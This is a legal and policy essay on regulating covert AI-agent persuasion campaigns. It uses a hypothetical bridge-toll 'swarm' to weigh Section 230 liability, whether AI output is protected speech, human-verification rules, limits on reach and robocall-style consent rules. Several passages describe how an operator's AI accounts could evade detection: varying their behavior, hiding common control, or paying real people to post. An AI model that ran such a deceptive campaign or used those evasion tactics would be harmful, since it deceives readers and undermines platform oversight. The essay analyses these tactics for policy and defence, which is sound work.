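Suppose 50,000 people see one of the toll posts, and 20,000 of them would have opposed the toll anyway. If the post turns one viewer in a thousand against the toll, there are now 20,050 opponents. The chance that the post made the difference for any one of them is 50 in 20,050, or about 0.25%. For that chance to exceed 50%, the post would have to more than double the number of opponents, from 40% of viewers to over 80%. The strongest chatbots in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments moved opinion on one issue by 20 points. Starting from 40%, a shift that large would give a chance of one in three. These calculations assume that the post moved nobody the other way.

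The toll campaign could still decide the vote. If the toll lost by 40 votes and the post had swayed 50 voters, the post was almost certainly responsible for the result, although nobody could name the 50. Foreseeability would be less of an obstacle than in the Buffalo case, since a platform can easily foresee that political posts will influence votes. But the obvious plaintiff would be the transport department that lost the toll revenue. It would be seeking damages for political persuasion, which the First Amendment almost certainly rules out when the posts are lawful opinion.

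Class actions help when a company does a small, similar harm to many people. If a bank overcharges a million customers by $3 each, one suit can recover $3 million because the bank has records of who paid. But there is no record of who changed their mind because of a post, and viewers who ignored the post or already opposed the toll lost nothing.

State attorneys general are in a better position because they can often seek penalties for deceptive business practices without proving that each consumer suffered a loss. The sums can be enormous; Stanciuc reports that four states demanded $1.4 trillion from Meta. If a platform told users that it removed networks of fake accounts but knowingly left the toll swarm in place, a state could sue it for that false assurance. Section 230 would be a weak defense because the suit would concern the company's own statement. But the suit would punish the false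 assurance without limiting the posts' reach, and a platform could avoid the risk by promising less.

People could also sue the operator, which has no Section 230 defense for posts its own agents wrote. They would have to find the operator first, and most would face the same difficulties proving injury and causation.

### Bills to remove the shield

Several bills in Congress would narrow Section 230 for recommendations. The JAMA Act would remove the protection when a personalized algorithm contributes to a physical injury or severe emotional harm. The Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act would do so for certain terrorism and civil rights claims. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would require large social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent their recommendation algorithms from causing foreseeable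 bodily injury or death. It would let injured people sue platforms that failed to take such care. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham want to repeal Section 230 altogether after a delay.

A law like the first three might have helped the mother in *Anderson*, whose daughter died after the platform recommended a specific video. It would have helped the Buffalo families less, because their main claims failed on causation. None of the three would cover the toll campaign, because losing an argument about a bridge causes no physical injury and does not support terrorism. If Congress extended one of them to political harm, courts would have to decide which opinions harm the people who hold them.

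Full repeal would expose the platform to some lawsuits over the campaign. If one of the invented posts accused a named engineer of taking bribes from the toll contractor, the engineer could sue the platform for defamation and would have a recognizable injury to prove. But that claim would depend on what the post said and whether it was false. The campaign could delete that post and keep the thousands that only argue against the toll.

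## Does it matter that no person wrote the message?

The operator of the toll campaign gave its agents a single instruction and has never read most of the 5,000 posts. If the posts for that reason have no author with First Amendment rights, a legislature could limit their spread more freely than it could limit the spread of a commuter's posts. *Buckley* and *Playboy* are obstacles to a reach rule largely because they protect speakers who want an audience. A law that limits only a program's audience might not have to pass even intermediate scrutiny.

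The program itself almost certainly has no rights. In 1983 a federal appeals court dismissed, in a footnote, the idea that a talking cat named Blackie had a right to free speech. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, sees no more reason to give rights to today's AI than to a toaster. But a limit on the posts might violate the rights of the company that built the model, the operator who runs it, or the readers who see what it writes, and the dispute is about those rights.

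### A test borrowed from copyright

*Of Slop and Swarms* (2026), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes a way to decide when a person is speaking through a machine. It starts with Stephen Thaler, who tried to register a picture with the US Copyright Office, listing his AI system as the only author. The office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that an author must be human. The essay would apply the office's two criteria to free speech.

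One criterion is how much a person contributed to the expression. In the 1880s the Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, because he had posed Wilde and chosen the costume and draperies. Someone who merely describes what a work should look like is not its author. The other criterion is how predictably the output follows from what the person did. A digital paintbrush puts color where the artist moves it, but an image generator produces details that nobody could have foreseen from the prompt.

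The essay applies the test to four cases:

| Case | Human contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist drafts an op-ed and uses AI to tighten the prose and check the grammar | The argument and the draft | Protected |
| An artist tries hundreds of prompts, then selects and arranges the images | The selection and arrangement | Only the selection and arrangement are protected |
| A campaign operative has a swarm write, post and optimize thousands of messages | A general objective | Unprotected |
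| A site publishes hundreds of AI-written news articles a day after nominal review | Little or none | Presumed unprotected unless reviewers made meaningful editorial choices |

The toll campaign closely resembles the third case. To avoid discouraging people who write with AI, the essay proposes that courts start by presuming that a person is speaking. In a borderline case, a writer could submit drafts or chat logs, and the other side would then have to show that the human role was too remote or a pretense. Courts would presume that no person is speaking when a system produces messages too fast for anyone to oversee, or entirely from general commands.

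Predictability is the weaker criterion. The toll operator can't predict the wording of a post but can be nearly certain that it will oppose the toll, so whether the post counts as predictable depends on how precisely a court describes it. Barthold (2026) points out in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land either. A campaign manager can't predict what 50 volunteers will say to voters, although each volunteer also has a right to speak.

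Copyright is also an imperfect model, because anyone may still publish a picture that the Copyright Office refuses to register, whereas the government may be able to suppress a message that a court refuses to treat as speech. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) argues that copyright needs a human author but that protected speech can exist without a human speaker.

### Speech that belongs to nobody

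*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) goes further than the Knight essay. Salib argues that because a company designs a chatbot to be able to say almost anything, the chatbot's answers don't express the company's thoughts any more than a child's remarks express the parents'. They don't express the user's thoughts either, since people usually ask a chatbot for something they haven't already thought of. Nor can the company claim the answers as corporate speech, because a corporation's speech rights come from those of the people in it, and none of those people is speaking.

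Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, replied in Lawfare that developers train their models to favor some kinds of content and inhibit others, so the output probably reflects the developers' views at least in part. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, side with Salib because they think models don't intend to communicate. But they accept that the more closely someone directs a model, the stronger the case for protecting what it produces. This may matter for the toll campaign, because its operator chose the subject and the side.

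Salib would still give AI output some protection under either of two theories. One treats a chatbot as a speaker that has no rights of its own but that Americans may want to hear. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The Supreme Court recognized the professors' interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, the Court let California stop journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face. Salib concludes that a genuine and legitimate reason is enough to limit what AI systems say.

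Both precedents come from the border and the prison, where the government has unusual power. Sunstein thinks the immigration setting explains *Kleindienst*. Salib answers with a 1945 case in which the Court protected a foreign union organizer from deportation because he already lived in the United States and so had free-speech rights. That case shows that the speaker's status matters, but it doesn't show that readers have so little protection on the open internet.

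Salib's other theory is closer to regulating reach. It treats AI output as a tool for speaking, like a loudspeaker, so courts would apply intermediate scrutiny, as they did in *Ward*. Salib would extend this to some rules that refer to content, citing a 1986 case in which the Court let a city restrict where adult theaters could open because the city aimed to prevent crime. That reasoning suits a rule against instructions for making chemical weapons, but it fits a limit on the toll posts poorly, since the state would be worried about the posts' effect on readers' opinions.

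Salib also expects evenhanded rules against false AI output to survive legal challenges, and names mass personalized propaganda as one reason to have them. But most of the toll posts are opinions, and some are accurate. Even on Salib's view, a legislature that supported the toll would struggle to show that a law aimed at those posts was evenhanded.

### What readers and developers can claim

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) think readers have the strongest free-speech claim. They rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The law burdened the addressee's rights, even though the sender was a foreign government. Americans likewise have a right to read Aristotle, although the dead have no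 constitutional rights. Volokh and colleagues conclude that a state can't keep people from reading AI-written arguments about abortion or climate change just because no person wrote them.

Salib replies that *Lamont* was mainly about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The card did have that effect, but the Court based its decision on the addressee's First Amendment rights, so Volokh and colleagues have the better reading. The Knight essay objects that the cases on readers' rights all involved human speakers. It also interprets *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) as requiring people who claim a right to listen to identify the speaker and the content that the government suppressed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that hearing a tree fall doesn't turn the crash into speech. But a chatbot's answer about the toll, unlike the crash, contains an argument that a listener can accept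 or reject.

Readers seem to have a stronger right to receive a chatbot's messages than a covert swarm's. Corliss Lamont knew he was getting a magazine from China, and a commuter who asks an assistant about the toll knows a machine is answering. People who read the swarm's posts think they are hearing from other commuters. They may have an interest in reading the arguments, but they also have an interest in knowing who is behind them. A law requiring the operator to disclose its identity would serve both interests.

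The danger of censorship is a better argument for protecting AI output, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the output. Sunstein imagines the law "No bot may speak ill of the president." If AI output had no protection, the government could enforce that law, a result Sunstein calls "abhorrent". Barthold compares a chatbot under government control to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where rewritten histories replace old political books, though a government could rewrite a chatbot's answers faster and without having to remove any books.

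A limit on every automated account, whatever it posts, carries much less of this danger because it doesn't let officials choose which opinions bots may express. A limit on automated posts about the toll would give them some of that choice. So a legislature that wanted to use the lower status of machine speech would still have good reason to write a neutral law.

Developers have a claim too. Barthold argues that they make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. In 2024, when Google's image generator produced pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis, people blamed Google, and the company changed the system. This shows that developers can control a model's general slant, but not that they intend to express what is in each answer. Volokh and colleagues make the same argument more cautiously, and admit that it may reach too far because almost any business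 decision can affect the content of a company's products.

A developer's rights don't help much with the toll campaign, since the operator has a position on the toll but the company that built the model probably doesn't. Sunstein regards AI as a person's instrument when someone prompts it to produce particular material. But if a robot acts independently, a limit on what it says probably doesn't restrict its maker's speech, just as silencing Frankenstein's monster wouldn't silence Dr. Frankenstein. The toll campaign falls between these two cases, because the operator chose the swarm's purpose and nothing else. Mei warns that denying protection to AI-generated content disregards human agency. That criticism is fairer when a person has chosen the message than when a system has chosen it alone.

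### What *Garcia* decided

One of the first rulings on the question came in a case about private chats. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

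In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. She held that the company could assert its users' rights. But it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that they are. She thought the chatbot resembled Justice Barrett's example of a platform that lets an AI tool decide what is hateful. She did not go as far as TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, which had urged her to follow copyright law and deny protection to output that lacks human intent.

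*Garcia v. Character Technologies* therefore doesn't establish that AI output is unprotected. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt". The company could have raised the defense again later, with evidence of how it designed and directed the chatbot. Conway also didn't decide how much protection the output would get if it counted as speech.

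The free-speech group FIRE wanted an appeals court to review the case immediately. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early rulings on a new technology can become the default for decades, and that Conway had not considered everyone whose rights were at stake. The parties settled instead. They released few details, according to Legal Newsline, and Conway confirmed the dismissal in a January 7, 2026 order.

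A state defending a limit on AI swarms could cite Conway's doubts, but they do not bind other courts. Her reasoning would also be less useful against an operator who had told a system which side to take. Character Technologies let its chatbot talk about whatever users brought up and was not trying to persuade them of anything in particular.

### Proving that a person wrote it

If the law protects people's posts but not machines', someone has to tell them apart. In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, argues that much of the burden of proving who wrote a post would fall on people. In a lawsuit, a court can examine prompts, drafts and account records, but a platform sorting millions of posts often has only the text.

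Branum says that AI detectors are too unreliable for this, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of its own detector in 2023. That point is partly out of date, because newer detectors are much better on longer passages. The stronger objection is that even a perfect detector could show that a model produced the text, but not whether a person chose it, edited it or decided to stand behind it. A file's signed history can show that someone used an AI tool, and a personhood credential can show that a real person controls the account, but neither shows who is responsible for the words.

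Branum expects platforms and governments to settle for checking whether a real person is present. The company World scans people's irises to certify that each is a unique human, and says it has done this for nearly 18 million people. Other designs would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. People would still have to enroll somewhere, perhaps by showing documents, and enrollment records can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at another company may have exposed about 70,000 images of government IDs.

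These checks conflict with a long tradition of anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". Posts against a bridge toll are much like her leaflets. A bridge employee might have good reason to criticize the toll anonymously, and might stay silent if posting required an iris scan.

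A state could try to avoid *McIntyre* by citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before they view sexual material online. Minors have no right to see that material, so the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. Branum warns that a state could use the same reasoning to defend a rule that only verified humans may post. If machine output had no protection, the state could say that it was regulating machines and that the burden on people was a side effect.

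That defense would probably fail for a rule covering every post on a large platform, because *Paxton* concerned one kind of material and *McIntyre* concerned political speech, which courts protect most strongly. A milder rule that let anyone post but allowed platforms to recommend only verified accounts could be harder to challenge. The bridge employee could still speak anonymously, but to fewer people.

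Suppose 40,000 residents post about the toll, and the swarm runs 400 accounts. If 3% of the residents can't or won't verify themselves, the rule excludes 1,200 real people from recommendations, three times the number of fake accounts. The operator could also pay people with valid credentials to post the swarm's messages.

Proving whether a person wrote a message isn't always a problem. Branum notes that a state can require a known company's chatbot to identify itself without checking whether anyone else is human. It can also prosecute an operator it has already found, and use the operator's records to show who wrote what.

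### Which cases the threshold can sort

With those records, the Knight essay's test gives clear results at the extremes. A commuter who writes a complaint in Polish and has an AI system translate it is plainly the speaker, and so is someone who dictates a rough argument and asks for better grammar. An operator who issues one instruction and never looks at the posts has the weakest claim to being the speaker, although Barthold would say that a human choice anywhere in the chain is enough.

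Many campaigns would fall in between. Suppose the toll operator writes 20 arguments and tells the agents to produce 250 versions of each. Every post then makes a point that a person chose, in words that nobody could have predicted. A court might protect the 20 arguments but not the 250 versions of each. That distinction would be a sensible basis for limiting near-copies, since the operator could still make each argument. But the essay doesn't say whether a court should divide a message this way, and it leaves open how to handle work in which human and machine contributions are hard to separate.

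Human review is even harder to assess. An employee who spends three seconds approving each of the 5,000 posts would finish in just over four hours, which would probably count as nominal review under the essay's approach. Spending 30 seconds on each of 6,250 drafts and rejecting a fifth of them would take about 52 hours and look more like the artist's selection. An operator could gain some protection for a little more than a week's wages. The posts would be just as deceptive, and rejecting the weakest drafts would probably make them more persuasive.

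The essay's answer for the artist also works less well for speech than for copyright. Copyright law can protect the arrangement while letting anyone copy the individual images, but a limit on how many people see the toll posts would restrict both the employee's selection and the machine's sentences.

Branum's example of a hybrid case is a campaign volunteer who told an agent weeks ago to promote a candidate and hasn't supervised it since. Under the essay's presumption, the agent's latest post would probably have no protected speaker. If a court instead treated the volunteer's instruction as adopting everything the agent later posted, the post would be the volunteer's speech. Volokh and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that tests based on human involvement would lead to "murky line-drawing".

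The test is least useful once a post begins to spread. A commuter who shares one of the toll posts approvingly has adopted its message, so limiting that share restricts a person's speech even if a machine wrote the original. A state could perhaps limit the first recommendations of a machine-written post under a weaker standard. But posts often reach large audiences because people share them, so the posts that are most important to slow are also the ones that people are most likely to have adopted as their own speech.

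## Can a limit on reach avoid judging content?

A state that can't tell whether a person wrote a post could try a limit that ignores both the author and the message. Platforms already count views, shares and payments, so they can apply such a limit without reading the posts. But the simplest limits would have little effect on the toll campaign, and the most effective ones require someone to find out who controls its accounts.

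| Design | What someone must know | Neutral toward content? | How the toll campaign could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or cap on fast-spreading posts | How many people have seen or shared each post | Yes, if it covers every post | Spread the message across thousands of posts |
| Friction on sharing | When someone shares a post, and sometimes how often others already have | Yes, if it covers every post | Have its agents click through the prompts or write new posts |
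| Limits on personalized ranking | Which data the ranking software uses | Yes, unless it covers only some subjects | Gain followers and post constantly |
| Limits on paid or automated delivery | Who sent or paid for the message, how, and whether the recipient agreed | Yes, unless some subjects are exempt | Move to a channel the law doesn't cover |
| Limits on coordinated accounts | Who controls each account | Yes, if it depends only on control | Hide the common control or pay real people to post |

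### Caps and pauses on fast-spreading posts

Suppose a post reaches 10,000 people in an hour. Under a pause, the platform would stop recommending it for, say, six hours, though followers would still get it and anyone could search for it. Under a cap, the platform would stop recommending it permanently. To apply either rule, the platform needs only a count of viewers.

The evidence for limiting reach is mostly indirect. A small share of posts gets a large share of the views, so a limit on popular posts would apply where much of the persuasion probably happens. It would also cover material that a ban on falsehoods misses, such as widely viewed stories about rare deaths after COVID-19 vaccination. But the same limit would have slowed a popular story reporting that the vaccines worked.

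Tam (2025), in *Reclaiming the Marketplace of Ideas from the Digital Cauldron of Illicit Loves*, proposes such a limit as a time, place and manner rule on the volume of online speech, modeled on *Ward*. Tam relies on a graph that Mark Zuckerberg published to explain Facebook's moderation. It shows engagement, such as likes and comments, rising as posts get closer to what Facebook prohibits. Facebook trained AI systems to find these borderline posts and show them to fewer people, which requires a judgment about each post. Tam would instead limit engagement for every post, regardless of content, and calls engagement an "exceptionally good proxy" for harmful content.

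The graph doesn't show that. Even if borderline posts get more engagement than others, most posts with high engagement may be harmless. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 posts are borderline, and 5% of them exceed the limit, compared with 1% of the rest. The limit would then catch 5 borderline posts and 99 others.

Using engagement as a proxy also creates a legal problem. If a state limits popular posts because they tend to be harmful, its reason refers to their content, and *Ward* requires a reason that doesn't. Tam's better justification is that very uneven amplification is itself harmful because a few voices come to dominate what everyone hears. That reason is neutral, but it resembles the aim of restricting some speakers to make others relatively louder, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Buckley*. Tam also acknowledges that time, place and manner rules normally apply to public property.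 Social media platforms are private, though Tam thinks the Court might come to treat them as partly public.

Tam doesn't say how high the limit should be, and calls the design of such a rule a "thorny and unresolved problem". The article also considers making engagement less profitable. The law professor Lawrence Lessig has suggested a tax on advertising profits that would rise steeply once users' engagement passed a healthy level. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson prefer a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, so a platform with $2 billion in such revenue would owe $750 million. Either tax could be collected without reading any posts. But a platform with less incentive to increase engagement might still recommend the toll posts, so these taxes seem better suited to reducing compulsive scrolling than covert persuasion.

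An operator can stay under any per-post limit by posting the same message many times. Platforms could partly prevent this by giving each file a digital fingerprint and counting all its copies together. They already use fingerprints from a tool called PhotoDNA to recognize known images of child abuse. Matching identical files doesn't require judging what they say.

However, the toll campaign's agents write each post from scratch. To count their posts together, software would have to detect that "the toll will cost commuters $1,000 a year" and "I can't find another thousand for a bridge" make the same argument. That would be sorting posts by content, and it would also count every sincere commuter's posts making that argument toward the campaign's total.

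### Friction on sharing

Friction makes sharing slower or less convenient without forbidding it. A platform might ask people to confirm that they want to share a post, or remove the share button once a post has passed through several people. The effect on a post's audience depends on how much of that audience comes from sharing. If each viewer brings in an average of *R* new viewers by sharing, and *R* is below 1, the total is roughly:

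Total views = first views / (1 − *R*)

Suppose 1,000 people see a post directly from the account that wrote it. If *R* is 0.9, sharing raises the total to 10,000. If friction cuts sharing by a fifth, *R* falls to 0.72 and the total to about 3,600. For a post that people rarely share, with an *R* of 0.1, the same friction lowers the total only from 1,111 to 1,087. Friction therefore mainly reduces the spread of posts that people share often. It would hardly affect the thousands of toll posts that get a few hundred views each.

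Companies have tried to limit reach without judging content. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter began opening a comment box when people pressed the retweet button. The company later said that sharing had fallen by about 20%, and it dropped the change that December. In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. It reported a 70% drop in such messages. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it based the limit on how often a message had been forwarded, not on its content.

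These figures come from the companies and measure sharing, not persuasion. The Facebook experiment that reduced reshared posts in people's feeds did not detectably change their political attitudes. Friction also works better on people than on software, because a person may decide that a post isn't worth a second click, while an AI agent can click through any number of prompts. The campaign would lose some of the real people who share its posts, but its own accounts could keep sharing.

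### Changing how feeds rank posts

California's SB 976 limits personalized ranking for minors. For adults, Tam suggests making the chronological feed the default and letting people opt in to recommendations. According to Tam, every major platform except TikTok already offers a chronological feed, but it is often hard to find. A regulator could check compliance by examining which data the software uses, without looking at any posts.

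A chronological feed is easy to flood, however. Suppose a commuter follows 100 accounts, five of which secretly belong to the toll campaign. If the other 95 each post twice a day and the campaign's five each post 40 times a day, the campaign supplies 200 of the 390 posts in the feed, or just over half. Limiting how many posts the feed shows from each account would reduce that share without anyone having to read the posts. In the experiments on X and Meta's platforms, switching established users to a chronological feed did little to change their political views.

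Another experiment did change how people felt, but it ranked posts by their content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which *Science* published in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days and reordered them for the next seven.

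A large language model scored each political post on eight criteria, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that met at least four counted as hostile. The extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some participants, and for others it added more of them near posts they were already seeing. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

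Participants rated their feelings toward supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more became 2.48 points colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between America's parties. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The experiment also doesn't show how long the gain lasted.

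Because a language model chose the posts by reading them, this is evidence for ranking by content. No group had the same number of posts moved at random or by popularity, so the experiment can't show that a neutral rule would work. In an exploratory analysis, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This counts against Tam's proposal, because an engagement limit would probably not have singled out the hostile posts.

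A state that ordered platforms to rank posts this way would have to decide which candidates are undemocratic, since support for them is one of the eight criteria. Courts would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to such an order. But a platform could adopt the method voluntarily, and the experiment shows that a browser extension can apply it without the platform's cooperation. A law could require platforms to allow such tools and let users choose the criteria.

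Even this kind of ranking would miss most of the toll campaign, because a post complaining about a bridge toll doesn't attack a party or support political violence. Catching such posts would take a different filter, one that recognizes opposition to the toll.

### What robocall law shows

Paid posts are the easiest to count, because the platform has a record of each sale. A law could limit how many paid views one buyer may get, or how finely a buyer may target an audience. In the experiment that used Meta ads to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, nearly all of the costs went on recruitment, which suggests that such limits could matter. However, *Buckley* is a serious obstacle to a cap on paid political views, and an operator could get around a cap by splitting its purchases among several companies.

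The United States has regulated one kind of automated delivery since 1991. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires callers to get consent before calling a person's cellphone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this requirement covers AI-generated voices. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that callers may still use AI voices if they follow the rules, although some headlines said that the FCC had banned AI robocalls. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), the ruling also covers calls in which a live agent controls the artificial voice so that the agent seems to be speaking.

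The consent rule lets the government act against a deceptive call without judging its content. In 2020, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas got robocalls falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the two men responsible faced criminal charges and a fine of about $5.1 million. The fine was for calling cellphones without consent, so the FCC didn't have to prove that the warning was false.

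Recipients can also sue for at least $500 per unlawful call without having to prove that the call changed their minds. Most suits over the toll posts, by contrast, would fail because plaintiffs couldn't prove causation. If the campaign made 10,000 robocalls without consent, it could owe $5 million even if nobody believed them.

The act is still in force, but in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the FCC's interpretations of it do not bind federal trial courts. The law firm Troutman lists the AI ruling among the orders that defendants may now contest. JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* reports that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit and a trial court in Maryland have already rejected another FCC rule, which required written consent for telemarketing robocalls, because they found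 no basis for it in the statute. The AI ruling is probably safer, because a computer's imitation of a voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial voice". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) also argues that AI callers still need consent.

Text messages are a bigger gap. The act also restricts calls and texts from automatic dialing equipment, but in 2021 the Supreme Court sharply narrowed the definition of that equipment. The National Consumer Law Center says this part of the law now applies far less to texts. Several courts have also held that a text message is generally not an artificial voice. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* reports that in July 2026 another appeals court held that people can't sue over texts under the act's do-not-call provision. The toll campaign could therefore avoid much of the law by having its agents text voters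 instead of calling them. A rule that describes a specific technology can quickly become outdated, even if it is neutral toward content.

In August 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC for an exemption for calls as well. It would let callers make noncommercial political calls to cellphones with an artificial voice, including an AI voice, without consent. The FCC invited comments in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the exemption would limit the number of calls and let people opt out. In effect, a cap on reach would replace the consent requirement. The request was still pending on October 20, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled on it before the midterm elections.

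Club for Growth's president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that the petition asks for the same treatment the FCC already gives calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments. In his view, talking to voters deserves at least as much constitutional protection as those routine messages. Opponents expect more unwanted calls. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) also warns of deepfakes that mimic recognizable voices. EPIC told the FCC that the exemption lacks a workable definition. A call from a construction company about the cost of bridge repairs, for example, could be political, commercial or both, and someone would have to listen to it to decide.

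McIntosh has a point, because a law that exempts delivery updates but not political calls favors some subjects. But that could be a reason to remove exemptions rather than add one. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), consultants who wanted to make political robocalls challenged the act because Congress had exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. The Supreme Court agreed that this exemption was unconstitutional, but it struck down the exemption and left the ban in place.

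A similar consent rule could work for social media. Following an account is a form of consent, so a law could let platforms deliver posts to followers but not recommend them to people who hadn't asked for recommendations. The analogy is imperfect, since a recommended post doesn't interrupt people the way a phone call does. Also, people who followed one of the campaign's invented commuters would have agreed to hear from a neighbor, not from an operator running several hundred accounts.

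### Counting accounts that belong together

Suppose a state decides to limit accounts instead of posts and allows each account 10,000 views a week from recommendations. If the toll operator has 500 accounts, the arithmetic is simple:

500 accounts × 10,000 views = 5 million views

Under the cap, a local newspaper that posts under its own name would have one account and 10,000 views, while the swarm would get 500 times as many. Without the cap, a popular newspaper might have got more recommended views than the whole swarm. A limit that ignores who controls the accounts could therefore leave honest speakers worse off relative to the campaign.

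To hold the operator to the same 10,000 views, the platform would have to link all 500 accounts and count their views together. If it found and removed 90% of the accounts, the remaining 50 could still get 500,000 views. It would have to remove 499 to bring the operator down to 10,000, and the operator could keep opening new ones.

The cap must therefore apply to the operator, and the platform can enforce it in two ways. It can check identities so that one person can't open 500 accounts, although this burdens people who have good reasons to post anonymously. Or it can look for signs that accounts are working together.

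Tam doubts that anyone can identify harmful coordination neutrally, and calls the task "all but futile". People coordinate to share a photo of Barack and Michelle Obama on their anniversary or to promote a charity, and their behavior can look much like a propaganda campaign's. The difference is in motive, which software can't observe. Tam also cites the law professor Evelyn Douek, who argues that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree.

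But a law doesn't have to judge motives if it covers only accounts under common control. It would apply to one operator running 500 accounts, who isn't associating with anyone, but not to 500 residents who exercise their right to organize by agreeing to post against the toll on the same morning. Evidence of common control can come from payments, devices, login records and the software that schedules the posts, none of which depends on whether the accounts support or oppose the toll. Tam's objection is much stronger against a rule that covers any group of people acting together.

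Evidence of common control may still be hard to find. Olejnik and colleagues note that AI accounts can write in different voices, join a discussion at different times and keep stable identities for long periods. The useful signals are in the accounts' behavior over time, such as how they divide roles or change tactics after feedback. Those signals may become clear only after the campaign has ended. Researchers and journalists have even less evidence to examine, because platforms restrict access to the data.

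Unusually consistent behavior is one possible sign of an AI persona. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models, most of which could run on ordinary high-end hardware, write about 180 Reddit discussions in eight political personas. The models generally kept to their assigned views and tone, and expressed those views more strongly when replying to a counterargument. Olejnik suggests that defenders look for accounts whose behavior is unusually stable across different settings. The study didn't test whether this would distinguish the personas from people. Some people, especially committed activists, are also predictable, and an operator could tell its agents to vary their behavior.

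Facebook keeps its exact thresholds for detecting coordination secret to make them harder for operators to work around. A legislature, however, has to state publicly what a law forbids, and a more precise definition makes it easier for an operator to stay just outside it. Congress could define common control in general terms and leave the technical signals to platforms, but accounts would then lose reach for reasons their owners couldn't easily check, so the owners would need a way to appeal.

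Even perfect detection of fake accounts wouldn't stop an operator from using real ones. Olejnik and colleagues describe campaigns in which real people post messages that an AI system has shaped centrally. If the operator paid 500 residents $20 each to post its arguments, the campaign would cost $10,000 and every account would belong to a real person. A state could require the residents to disclose the payments, as it can for other political spending. A cap on coordinated accounts would then restrict people who chose to post the message, even if they did it for the money.

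### What neutral limits cost

A neutral limit may do the most harm to people whose messages are urgent. Suppose a resident posts at noon that police have moved the start of a 2 p.m. march against the toll, and the post spreads quickly. A six-hour pause on recommendations would keep it from many of the people who needed it until the march was over. The toll campaign has months to persuade voters and would lose very little from the same pause. Such a pause would also hurt breaking news.

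Limits on recommendations also favor speakers who already have an audience. An account with 80,000 followers might reach 50,000 people with a post, 45,000 of them followers. If the platform stopped recommending posts to non-followers, the account would lose a tenth of those viewers, while a resident with 200 followers whose post would have reached 20,000 people would lose at least 99%. The larger account may well have gained its followers through the same recommendations before the law took effect.

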